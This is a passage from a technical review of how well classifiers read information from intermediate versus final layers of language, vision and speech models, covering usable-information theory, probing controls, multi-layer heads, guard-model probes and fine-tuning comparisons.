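Accuracy falls almost to chance even though the label is linearly accessible at both layers, because the adaptation method fails to use the information in the last layer. Standardising the features would fix this. Using a million examples instead of 100, with the same penalty, would also bring the share back to 99%. Some of the gain from reading normalised activations in language models may come from a milder version of this effect.

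### Information that a given classifier can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar puzzle. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information (the ordinary mutual information) about an opponent's plans as the decrypted one, yet only the decrypted one is useful to someone who can't break the code. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

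H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct label y after seeing x, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach without seeing x. The V-information is H_V(Y) minus the lowest average loss they can reach after seeing x. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. For linear regression, it equals R² (the share of variance explained) times the variance of the label, up to a constant factor.

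V-information can rise with depth because a block can perform computations that the probe can't. It can also fall while the Shannon information stays constant. The table compares three layers that all determine the clickbait label b, where s is an unrelated sign and a is the unrelated number from the rescaling example.

| Features | Shannon information | V-information, one hidden layer | V-information, linear |
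|---|---|---|---|
| (b, s) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (b × s, s) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (100a, 0.01b) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The middle row is the earlier example in which a block multiplies two signs. That block destroys all the linear V-information, and a block that reversed the multiplication would restore it.

The last row shows a limitation of V-information. It depends on the best predictor in the family, regardless of how many examples are needed to find that predictor, so it does not reflect the damage from rescaling unless the family excludes large weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) addresses part of this problem by also counting the bits needed to describe the probe.

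V-information falls towards the end of some language models. In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much each layer supports an answer stated in the supplied text. In the Llama models, intermediate layers generally held more usable information than the last. The only decoder in their predictive family is the logit lens, which should favour the last layer, so the fall is more surprising. But it may only mean that the later layers shift the prediction from the answer in the text to one memorised in training.

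They also tried multiplying the vectors of one intermediate layer by five before running the remaining layers. They chose the layer using separate examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on a set of factual questions with supplied text rose from 57.7% to 73.9%. Multiplying by five adds no information, so the answer was already available at that layer but had too little influence on the output. This fits the view that later layers make some features relatively weak, though the experiment tested the model's own answers rather than a new head.

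### How much of a score belongs to the probe

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much of a task a probe learns by itself. It gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always get the tag for a past-tense verb. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on real part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

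| Probe and layer of ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Adding a hidden layer at layer 1 barely improves accuracy on the real tags but greatly improves memorisation. Layer 1 does slightly better than layer 2 on the real tags, but it also does better on the random ones, so its lead on the real tags may come from making the word easier to recognise rather than from representing grammar better.

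Hewitt and colleagues later tested this explanation with conditional probing. They train one probe on the word's embedding together with the layer being tested, and a second on the embedding and zeros. The difference in their scores measures what the layer adds to the embedding. In ELMo, measuring layers this way halved layer 1's lead on broad part-of-speech tags, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits of linear V-information. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, part-of-speech information fades in the later layers when measured with an ordinary probe. The part that fades is what the embedding already supplies, such as the fact that "the" is an article, while the part that depends on context remains accessible in much deeper layers.

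The correction did not change the results for names or for the tone of a text, so word identity can't be the general reason probe scores change with depth.

Pimentel and colleagues object to using selectivity to choose a probe. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so researchers should use the strongest probe available. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports another difficulty with selectivity. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

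A strong probe is the right tool for testing whether the last layer still holds a feature. But someone with 32 labelled headlines needs to know how easily a small head can extract that feature, and a linear probe with suitable controls measures that better.

Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear what the control should be for whole texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position instead of word identity, because its probes could have scored well by recognising where in a chain of reasoning a vector came from. Shuffling the labels among vectors at the same position lowered the scores of all 50 probes, so the probes had learned more than position. A study of clickbait could control for headline length in the same way.

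### Features that are readable but unused

Belinkov also warns that a successful probe doesn't show that the original model uses the feature. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the 12-layer BERT uses a feature by removing it. They trained a linear classifier to predict the feature, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT still predicted words correctly.

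The table gives results for the last layer, where BERT's word accuracy before any removal was about 94%. BERT's input in this test included the words it was predicting.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
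| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's output head clearly depends on part of speech or something closely related to it. It doesn't need information about where phrases begin, even though a probe can detect this with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the property's importance for word prediction.

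Whether the original model uses a feature matters little for adaptation, because a new head can be trained to use features that the original head does not. But the phrase result counts against a strong version of the specialisation account, in which the last layer keeps only what helps with its own prediction. Phrase boundaries remained linearly accessible at the last layer even though the output head did not require them.

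Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers, ran the rest of BERT and probed the layers above. When they removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Later blocks had restored most of the information, even though a linear probe at the layer of removal would have suggested that it was gone. When they removed it from a higher layer, the loss was 17 to 46 points.

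The removal deleted only what linear classifiers could detect, so the later blocks could rebuild the property from non-linear traces. They may also have used BERT's special tokens, which the removal left unchanged. Either way, this is good direct evidence that a feature can be hard to read at one layer and still be recoverable. The last layer has no later blocks, so a new head would have to recover the feature itself.

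### Separating the explanations at the last layer

A more direct test is to keep the last layer fixed and improve the head until it performs as well as a probe on the middle layer. The improvement that closes the gap shows why the original head did worse.

| Change to the last-layer head | What it means if the gap closes |
|---|---|
| Standardise the features and tune the penalty | The feature was linearly accessible, but the original training failed to use it |
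| Add a hidden layer | The feature was present but not linearly accessible |
| Replace averaging with attention over all tokens | The layer held the feature, but averaging hid it |

The middle-layer head needs the same improvement, since a better head may raise both scores. The test also needs plenty of labels, because with only 32 labeled headlines, a head with a hidden layer could fail to learn the right function even if the feature is there. If no head closes the gap with plenty of labels, the feature may be lost for practical purposes, even though the exact vectors still identify the text.

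Part of this evidence comes from vision experiments by Odonnat and colleagues, who had already standardised the features, so differences in scale can't explain the last layer's whole gap. The activation gave 42% of the possible gain at the last layer and 78% at the best layer. The last block computes its activation just before its final addition to the residual stream, so at least the 42% must come from features that survived almost to the end of the network.

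The final step may discard these features, or the last layer may still hold them in a form that averaging obscures. In the second case, a non-linear head applied to each image patch before averaging might recover them even if one applied to the averaged vector fails.

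## Methods that read several layers at once

When it isn't clear which layer suits a task, a classifier can take several layers as input and learn during training how to use them. This can also help when no single layer holds all the information the task needs in a form the classifier can use. But the classifier is then larger and harder to fit with few labelled examples.

### The weighted sum from ELMo

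Peters and colleagues introduced the simplest method in 2018 with ELMo, one of the language models that Liu and colleagues later probed. Each layer gets one learned weight, and the head reads the total:

y = W γ (s(0) h(0) + s(1) h(1) + … + s(L) h(L))

This mix is a weighted average of the layers, with positive weights that add up to one, multiplied by a scale γ. Its original purpose was to give classifiers better features, but Tenney and colleagues used it to work out which layers of BERT hold each kind of knowledge. For Llama 3 8B, it needs only 33 mixing weights, one for the embeddings and one for each block.

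With so few weights the mix can hardly overfit, but it is also quite rigid. Write c(k) for the change that block k adds to the residual stream. Each h(l) is then the embedding plus the changes c(1) to c(l), so the sum inside the brackets equals

h(0) + t(1) c(1) + … + t(L) c(L), with t(k) = s(k) + … + s(L)

Because t(k) never increases with k, the mix can give a late block's change less weight than an early block's, but never more.

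The mix also can't subtract one layer from another. Suppose layer 10 outputs the single number b + n, where b is +1 for clickbait and −1 for ordinary news, and n is unrelated noise. By layer 20 the model has removed b, and only n is left. With weight s on layer 10 and 1 − s on layer 20, the sum is

s(b + n) + (1 − s)n = sb + n

so the noise stays at full strength whatever the weight. Concatenation, which places the layers side by side, gives a linear head two separate inputs. It can then subtract the second from the first and recover b exactly.

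Ulanovski and colleagues tried a weighted sum of layers on four language models and five classification tasks. It did worse than the last layer alone in 11 of the 20 cases. A weighted sum can match the last layer by putting nearly all its weight there, so rigidity can't explain the worse results. Either training failed to find those weights, or the two classifiers were trained differently.

### Head2Toe, an early method for images

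The idea that last-layer adaptation discards useful features comes in large part from *Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022). The work is now mainly of historical interest because it used image networks pretrained only on ImageNet's thousand categories, but later methods follow its approach closely.

Full fine-tuning often beats last-layer adaptation, even when it adjusts millions of weights using only a thousand labelled images. Evci and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning mostly "exposes existing features buried deep in the net" and creates few new ones. If so, a head trained directly on those features should do about as well as full fine-tuning.

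They support this with an approximation. Let F(x; w) be the network's output for input x with pretrained weights w, and let w* be the fine-tuned weights. If fine-tuning moves each weight only slightly, then

F(x; w*) ≈ F(x; w) + Σ c_i(x) h_i

where the sum runs over all the neurons in the network and h_i is the activation of neuron i. The activations appear because the effect of a small change to a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. If the coefficients c_i(x) were the same for every input, the correction would be an ordinary linear head on features from all layers. That is a strong condition, because a neuron's effect on the output depends on which later neurons are active, and this varies from image to image.

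The method has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the frozen network and collect activations from every layer, averaging over neighbouring positions to reduce their number.
2. Scale the features from each layer to a common overall length, so that no layer dominates.
3. Train a linear head on all of them with a group-lasso penalty.
4. Rank the features by the size of their weights and keep the top fraction, which cross-validation on the training set determines.
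5. Train a new linear head on the features that remain, with no penalty.

The group lasso does the selecting. If w_ij is the weight from feature i to label j, the penalty is proportional to

Σ_i s_i, with s_i = √(Σ_j w_ij²)

It treats a feature's weights as a unit, so it pushes whole features towards zero, not just single weights. In a two-label task, a feature with weights 3 and −4 scores 5, while the method would probably drop one with weights 0.3 and 0.4, which scores 0.5. The first head may have more than a million features, and the method often keeps a few thousand of them.

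Evci and colleagues tested it on VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each. The table gives average accuracy by type of task for a 12-layer vision transformer.

| Tasks | Last layer | Head2Toe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images (7) | 59.7 | 71.3 | 65.2 |
| Specialised cameras, such as satellite and medical images (4) | 78.0 | 82.6 | 81.7 |
| Artificial scenes (8) | 34.2 | 46.6 | 52.2 |
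| All 19 | 52.8 | 63.3 | 63.2 |

Head2Toe and fine-tuning tie overall, but their results differ widely on some tasks. When the task is to locate a shape in a picture, Head2Toe gets 53.3% and fine-tuning 74.5%, probably because averaging over positions blurs the information this task needs. Fine-tuning also has the higher average on artificial scenes, which look least like ImageNet photographs, although Evci and colleagues say that Head2Toe beats fine-tuning on images unlike the pretraining data. They tried 24 settings for Head2Toe and only four for fine-tuning, because each fine-tuning run takes much more compute.

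Head2Toe gives a large and consistent gain over using the last layer alone, but very little of it comes from selecting features. A head trained on all the features with the same kind of penalty already reaches 62.7%. On ResNet-50, the older network in the study, the last layer alone reaches 57.0%, the best head without selection reaches 64.6%, and Head2Toe reaches 65.8%.

A control experiment on ResNet-50 helps rule out the simplest explanation, which is that more features always help. Adding one earlier layer to the last one improved accuracy by 3.5% on average. Adding the same number of features from the last layer of a second, separately trained network fell about 1% short of that, though the earlier layer had an advantage because it was chosen by test results.

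### Choosing a few complementary layers

In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) choose whole layers with a method called Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES). Unlike the method described earlier, which chooses a single layer without labels, LOES uses labels and looks for layers that complement each other. It usually picks three or four.

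LOES takes a sample of the training data. For each layer it puts the examples' vectors in a matrix X, one row per example, and the labels in a matrix Y with a 1 in the column of the correct label. A ridge regression then predicts Y from X:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

This formula gives the best weights directly, so no training run is necessary. The first layer that LOES picks has a low prediction error and variance spread evenly over many directions. To find the next one, it takes four steps:

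1. Predict each remaining layer's features from the layers already chosen, and keep only the part that this prediction misses.
2. Fit a ridge regression from that leftover part to the current error, Y minus the predictions so far.
3. Give the layer a score, where lower is better, and choose the layer with the lowest score.
4. Refit the chosen layer's original features to the labels, add the result to the predictions so far, and recompute the error.

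The score in step 3 is

score = error + α(1 − evenness) + γ · similarity − η · separation

Evenness is the average variance across directions divided by the standard deviation of those variances. Similarity is how closely the layer matches the most similar layer already chosen. Separation is the average area of the triangles formed by the centres of three classes, so it is small when the centres lie nearly on a line. The constants α, γ and η set how much each term matters.

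Step 4 fits each new layer to the full labels instead of the remaining error, so the combined predictions overshoot. If two layers can each predict 80% of the signal, their sum predicts 160%, and the remaining "error" is −60% of the signal. The third layer is then chosen largely for predicting the label again. This affects only the choice of layers, because LOES trains a new classifier on them afterwards.

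That classifier passes each chosen layer's output through a separate small adapter, which normalises the vector, reduces it to 256 numbers and applies a non-linear function. It then joins the results and applies a linear head. The paper calls this a linear probe, but the adapters make it non-linear.

The next table gives average accuracy on seven text classification tasks with the language model frozen. ModernBERT is a recent 22-layer variant of BERT.

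| Layers | ModernBERT | BERT large |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 54.3 | 67.6 |
| Last four | 56.3 | 70.1 |
| Four chosen by entropy | 61.1 | 71.3 |
| Four chosen by intrinsic dimension | 61.2 | 71.9 |
| Four chosen by LOES | 64.9 | 73.3 |

The gains also vary by language. When a multilingual model sorted requests to a voice assistant, LOES improved on the last layer by 1.4 points for English, 5.0 for Hindi and 7.9 for Urdu, but not at all for Japanese. In Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model, accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion rose from 37.8% to 69.1%, and two layers were enough to reach 69.0%.

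### Random layers do nearly as well

The improvement in ModernBERT is far larger than any single-layer gain reported earlier for language models. Batra and colleagues ran comparisons that may help explain why, using two of the tasks, both of which involve sorting requests to a digital assistant by topic.

| Layers of ModernBERT | Amazon requests | MTOP requests |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 62.8 | 78.1 |
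| Last four | 63.4 | 79.2 |
| Two at random | 69.3 | 89.1 |
| Three at random | 66.8 | 88.6 |
| Four at random | 77.5 | 93.9 |
| Four with the best individual probes | 78.8 | 94.6 |
| Four chosen by LOES | 78.5 | 94.5 |

Most of the LOES gain does not require choosing layers carefully. Four random layers achieve 93% of the gain on the Amazon requests and 96% on MTOP. Three random layers do worse than two, so it clearly matters which layers are drawn, and the remaining one-point gap between random and chosen layers may also be partly due to chance. A head with a separate small projection for each of the 22 layers does about as well as the four random layers, scoring 77.5% on the Amazon requests and 93.9% on MTOP.

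The improvement comes from reading layers that are far apart in the network, not simply from giving the classifier four times as many features. The last four layers provide just as many features but improve accuracy by about a point at most. In another run on MTOP, layer 3 alone scored 92.5%, compared with 81.4% for the last layer and 95.8% for four chosen layers, so a single early layer gave about three quarters of the benefit.

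BERT behaves differently. In the smaller version, combining layers improves accuracy on MTOP even though the single layer that LOES picks is no better than the last. The last layer alone scores 96.7% and the chosen layer 96.1%, but accuracy rises to 98.4% as the number of layers increases to ten. In the larger version, the last four layers alone provide 44% of the LOES gain on the seven tasks.

The ModernBERT figures are harder to interpret because every classifier trained for 15 passes through the data, whether or not it was still improving. If features in ModernBERT's last layer slow the optimiser down, that layer will score badly even if it could catch up with more training. Across both models, no method gets more than 17.5% right when sorting the Amazon requests by detailed intent, although the best methods reach 79% and 88% on the broad topics of the same requests, which suggests that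 some classifiers may have stopped too early. Training each classifier until its validation score stops improving would show how much of the gap is due to the fixed schedule.

When LOES used only the label-fitting error to choose four layers, they scored 90.6% on MTOP. Adding the evenness term, which doesn't use labels, raised this to 95.9%, and the other two terms then added almost nothing. Four random layers had scored 93.9% in a different run, so choosing layers only by how well they predict the labels may be worse than choosing at random. This may be because the chosen layers are too similar. In a speech experiment, LOES without the other terms picked layers 8, 10, 11 and 12, which are close together and probably hold much the same features.

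Batra and colleagues also trained a classifier on each of the 220 possible sets of three layers in the smaller BERT. On MTOP, the best set scored 97.8%, LOES 96.7% and the last layer 95.5%, so LOES achieved about half of the possible gain over the last layer. This comparison slightly understates how well LOES did, because the highest of 220 noisy scores tends to be too high.

Evidence from images also suggests that the exact choice of layers matters little. In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) join the summary-token vectors from all 12 layers of a DINOv2 model, compress them to 256 numbers with a four-stage network and use the result to classify images. On nine of the harder datasets in their study, all 12 layers averaged 85.6% accuracy, the upper half 85.3% and every second layer 84.7%, compared with 82.7% for the best single layer.

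The compressing network has about 22 million weights, compared with roughly 0.1 million in the single-layer probe, so some of the gain may come from its size. But access to all the layers isn't enough by itself. Another large head, which sends each image to a few specialised subnetworks, used the same joined features and averaged 89.6% over 16 datasets, compared with 89.5% for the best single layer and 91.4% for the compressing network.

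Di Salvo and colleagues motivate their method by reporting that between 18% and 76% of the images that the last-layer probe gets wrong are classified correctly by at least one earlier probe. As with the facts that BERT seems to forget, one correct earlier probe is enough, so there are many chances for a correct answer. In a medical dataset with only two labels, any probe that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. There, 69% of the errors are "recoverable" in this sense, but reading all the layers raises accuracy only from 87.2% to 87.5%.

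### Letting the layers of a language model interact

A linear head on concatenated layers can add and subtract features, but it can't change how it uses one layer based on what another layer contains. Several methods for larger language models can do this.

Depth-wise attention (DWAtt), which ElNokrashy and colleagues published in 2024, computes separate weights for mixing the layers for each text. As Ulanovski and colleagues describe it, the method sets these weights by comparing a query from the last layer with a key from each layer. The classifier might then rely mainly on layer 12 for one headline and on layer 25 for another. Ulanovski and colleagues object that the last layer still controls what the classifier gets from the others. If the last layer doesn't capture a text's sarcasm, for instance, its query may not give much weight to the layer that does.

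*InnerThoughts* (2025) trains a small separate network to answer multiple-choice questions from the last token's vector at every layer, in place of the model's own output matrix. On a collection of hard benchmarks, this improved results considerably and sometimes came close to supervised fine-tuning with a fraction of the computation. Because the new network is trained on labelled questions and the output matrix is not, gains over the original model's answers reflect both the training and the use of more layers.

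Ulanovski and colleagues treat the layers as points in a graph. Each point starts with the average of one layer's token vectors. In each round, the method sums the messages each point receives from its neighbours, and a small network combines the sum with the point's own vector. After one or two rounds, the method pools the points' vectors into one vector for a linear classifier.

In the simplest version, every layer is a neighbour of every other. The main version, the Cayley-Encoder, gives each point in the graph only four neighbours. Its points correspond to the 2 × 2 matrices of integers modulo n with determinant 1. Two points are neighbours if multiplying one matrix by either of two fixed matrices, or by the inverse of either, gives the other. This graph has few connections but short paths between all its points. The smallest such graph that fits Llama 3 8B has 48 points, of which 33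 hold the embeddings and layers and 15 start empty.

The next table averages the results over Pythia 410M, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, all frozen. Classification covers five tasks. The sentence similarity score is the rank correlation with human ratings on one benchmark, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Classification | Sentence similarity | Weights added to Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 55.2 | 37.7 | – |
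| Best single layer | 62.7 | 54.3 | – |
| Weighted sum | 56.0 | 41.6 | 33 |
| Small network on the last layer | 79.8 | 35.4 | 1.2 million |
| DWAtt | 82.8 | 48.6 | 3.3 million |
| Graph, all layers connected | 87.7 | 57.7 | 1.2 million |
| Cayley-Encoder | 87.9 | 59.8 | 1.2 million |

The Cayley-Encoder scores 33 points higher than the last layer on classification, but a small non-linear network on the last layer alone gains 25 of those points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a better head. The other layers add at most about 8 points, which is still substantial and is a fairer measure of their value than the full 33.

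The evidence for earlier layers is stronger on sentence similarity. The small network on the last layer doesn't help, while the best single layer adds 17 points without any training. The Cayley-Encoder adds another 5 or 6, but it was trained on similarity ratings. The right test of whether several layers are better than one would compare the Cayley-Encoder with a small network on the best layer.

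How the layers are connected seems to matter less than the paper's mathematics would imply. Each point has four neighbours and there are at most two rounds of messages, so information from one layer can reach at most 16 other points before the final pooling, and many pairs of layers exchange no information before then. On classification, a random graph with four neighbours per point averaged 87.8% over three of the models, against 87.3% for the Cayley-Encoder, but on sentence similarity the random graph did worse in 22 of 24 comparisons.

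Ulanovski and colleagues also found that labelling each vector with its layer usually made results worse. They conclude that communication between layers matters more than the identity of any layer. Consistent with this, their analysis of which points the classifier relied on found that all layers contributed about equally. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp differences between layers in probing studies, unless neighbouring layers are so redundant that almost any of them contains the necessary information.

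Averaging the tokens also loses some information. In Gemma 2 2B, giving every token in every layer its own point in the graph raised accuracy on Emotion, a dataset of texts labelled with six emotions, from 69.6% to 89.7%. This gain was larger than the one from replacing a small network on the last layer with the Cayley-Encoder, which raised accuracy from 59.1% to 69.6%. Keeping the tokens separate also raised accuracy in classifying the tone of lines of poetry, from 83.3% to 86.4%.

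### Classifying a prompt while the model answers it

Companies that run chatbots often use a second language model, called a guard model, to check each prompt for harmful content. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) replaces the guard model with a probe on the chatbot's own layers, which the chatbot has to compute anyway to answer the prompt.

Their probe first combines the tokens within each layer and then combines the layers. They tested three methods. The simplest takes the average or the maximum. The second gives each vector x a learned importance score, tanh(w · x), and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The third uses attention, which lets the vectors influence each other before the probe pools them.

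The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. The score for toxic prompts is F1, which is high only if the probe catches most of them and raises few false alarms. The score for emotion is accuracy.

| Method | Weights added | Toxic prompts | Emotion | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 0.003 million | 73.5 | 69.2 | 29.7 ms |
| Learned importance | 0.1 million | 80.5 | 84.6 | 30.9 ms |
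| Attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 87.7 | 40.3 ms |
| Classifier on the model's first output scores | 0.13 million or more | 77.8 | 64.1 | – |
| Separate T5 classifier | 780 million | 82.2 | – | 88.3 ms |

Without any check, the model takes 26.4 ms to generate a single token. Adding WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion weights, raises the total to 100.3 ms and roughly triples peak memory. On WildGuardMix, a larger set of harmful and harmless prompts, the attention probe scored 88.6 and WildGuard 88.9. The same three methods ranked in the same order on two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

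All three probes read every layer, so the differences between their results come from how they combine vectors and provide little evidence about the value of earlier layers. The closest last-layer comparison is ShieldHead, a published head that reads only the final layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. It scored 64.3 on toxic prompts. After training on WildGuardMix, the importance probe scored 64.8 on the same prompts and the attention probe scored 72.9. But ShieldHead had different training data and a different base model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

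The formula for the importance weights also guarantees a fairly even spread, which weakens the evidence for one of Meyoyan and Del Corro's conclusions. They found that no single layer dominated across all types of prompt, and take this as evidence that signs of toxicity are spread over many layers. Tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the largest weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. With 28 layers and the embeddings, no layer can get more than 21% of the total, and in a prompt of 500 tokens, no token can get more than 1.5%.

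The Emotion result for simple pooling also casts doubt on the baselines in the graph experiments. A linear head on a model with 3 billion weights reached 69.2%, whereas Ulanovski and colleagues report 34.2% for the last layer of Llama 3 8B and 27.9% for the weighted sum. The studies used different samples of the data and different pooling, but a gap this large suggests that the linear baselines in the graph study had too little training or too few examples, which would inflate that study's 33-point gain.

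### Faster decoding and robot control

Reading several layers also helps with predicting tokens, the task the last layer was trained for. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several upcoming tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. According to Meyoyan and Del Corro, EAGLE-3 (2025) found that a draft model predicts tokens much better from features at several depths of the large model than from the top layer alone. This may be because the last layer is specialised for the next token, while the draft model must also guess the ones after it.

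Many robot control policies pass camera images and an instruction through a pretrained vision-language model, and a second network, the action module, turns the resulting vectors into movements. In some designs, each of the action module's many layers reads a fixed layer of the vision-language model.

In *LayerRoute* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a small router at 18 points in the action module compares the module's current state with six layers of the vision-language model and mixes those layers accordingly. *LayerRoute* also lets the action module reread its own earlier states. It trains the whole system, including the vision-language model, so the experiment doesn't test frozen features.

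On the long tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop manipulation, the two additions raised one policy's success rate from 88.4% to 95.6%. They increased the number of weights by 0.31% and the response time by about 10%. In the next table, only the way the action module reads the vision-language model varies, and the rereading is kept throughout.

| How the action module reads the layers | Success on long tasks |
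|---|---|
| Original fixed layers | 93.8% |
| Equal mix of six layers | 92.2% |
| Fixed shallow layer | 91.2% |
| Fixed middle layer | 93.0% |
| Fixed deep layer | 94.2% |
| Learned mix that ignores the action module's current state | 94.8% |
| Learned mix that depends on the action module's current state | 95.6% |

Rereading earlier states accounts for 5.4 of the 7.2 points, and the learned mix beats a fixed deep layer by only 1.4. With 500 attempts per test, a success rate near 95% has a standard error of about one point. Even though Lu and colleagues average over three training runs, a 1.4-point difference is weak evidence that reading several layers is better than reading one well-chosen layer.

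They also tested a second policy, π0.5, on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts at each of three tasks. Its successes rose with the additions from 36 to 40 at picking up and placing a cube, from 27 to 29 at wiping a board, and from 13 to 16 at sweeping a table. The policy did better on all three tasks, but each difference is small enough to be due to chance.

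## Whether fine-tuning the whole network makes up the difference

Nearly all the gains described so far come from frozen models. Full fine-tuning also trains the pretrained weights, so it can change what reaches the last layer. If the later blocks weaken a feature that separates clickbait from news, fine-tuning can adjust those blocks to preserve it. The weakness of the frozen last layer might then not matter to anyone who can fine-tune the whole network.

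In a transformer that normalises only the input to each step, fine-tuning could in principle always close the gap to a single earlier layer. The last layer is

h(L) = h(l) + c(l+1) + … + c(L)

where c(k) is the change that block k adds to the stream. Both steps of a block end by multiplying their result by a matrix of weights. If training set these matrices to zero in every block after l, the later changes would vanish and the last layer would equal layer l. A head on the last layer could then do anything that a probe on layer l can do, apart from small differences due to the final normalisation. But nothing guarantees that training will find such weights, or better ones, when it has 32 headlines and eight billion weights to adjust.

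### An image model before and after fine-tuning

Odonnat and colleagues fitted linear probes to the layers of a vision transformer with 86 million weights before and after fine-tuning it on a new dataset. They did this for four datasets: photographs of 102 kinds of flower, the everyday images of CIFAR-10, and two badly degraded copies of CIFAR-10, one with altered contrast and one with speckle noise.

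Before fine-tuning, the last layer did well on the flowers and the clean images, but the advantage of intermediate layers grew as the images became less like the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, accuracy increased with depth up to the last layer on all four datasets, probably because the network, like Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, had been trained to predict the same categories as the probes.

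The rise shows that fine-tuning brings useful features to the top of the network, but not whether they are better than those in a frozen intermediate layer. To judge that, the fine-tuned model can be compared with a larger frozen model from the same family, with 307 million weights, which the team probed on the same four kinds of image.

| Dataset | Frozen, last layer | Frozen, best reading point | Smaller model, fine-tuned |
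|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 89.9 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 99.0 |
| Altered contrast | 90.2 | 91.6 | 97.2 |
| Speckle noise | 74.5 | 78.0 | 89.6 |

On speckle noise, the best reading point scores 3.5 points higher than the frozen last layer, and the fine-tuned model scores another 11.6 points higher despite being less than a third of the size. Some of that lead may come from random cropping and flipping of images, which only fine-tuning used. Still, the lead is hard to reconcile with Evci and colleagues' conjecture that fine-tuning mostly exposes features the network already has. A head that reads many layers of the frozen network at once might come closer to the fine-tuned model, but the table doesn't include one.

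Each fine-tuning run on the degraded images made 10,000 updates with 512 images per update, or about 800 passes through the 6,400 training images left after a fifth were set aside for validation. Fine-tuning doesn't always need many labels, though. The flower dataset has only ten training images per category, but flowers are also common in the pretraining images.

This control covers a single image model. It leaves open whether a language model would behave the same way with 16 headlines per label.

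### Reading several layers of a fine-tuned network

Even if fine-tuning improves the last layer, a head that uses several layers might still do better. Batra and colleagues tested this on a small DINOv2 image model, using LOES, their method for choosing complementary layers. They trained some heads on the last layer and others on three layers chosen by LOES, first with the model frozen and then with all its weights trainable.

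| Dataset | Frozen, last layer | Frozen, three layers | Fine-tuned, last layer | Fine-tuned, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 49.4 | 60.1 | 76.8 | 81.9 |
| Mini-ImageNet (everyday objects) | 93.7 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 81.3 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 76.3 | 83.1 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 61.6 | 68.6 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
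| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 83.4 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 68.5 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |

Fine-tuning the whole network removes more than half of the average advantage of reading three layers, reducing it from 4.6 points to 2.0. On Stanford Cars the advantage falls from 10.7 points to 5.1, and on CIFAR-100 it falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

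The layers near the top also become more useful after fine-tuning, as one would expect if fine-tuning carries features up from the middle of the network. With the model frozen, joining the last three layers adds only 0.7 points on Stanford Cars. After fine-tuning, it adds 2.5 points, about half what the three chosen layers add.

The last-layer head might close the remaining 5.1-point gap on Stanford Cars with more training, so the gap doesn't prove that the fine-tuned last layer lacks anything. The dataset has only about 8,000 training images, so 15 passes with 256 images per update come to fewer than 500 updates, compared with the 10,000 that Odonnat and colleagues used. The frozen model's 49.4% may likewise be due as much to slow training as to poor features.

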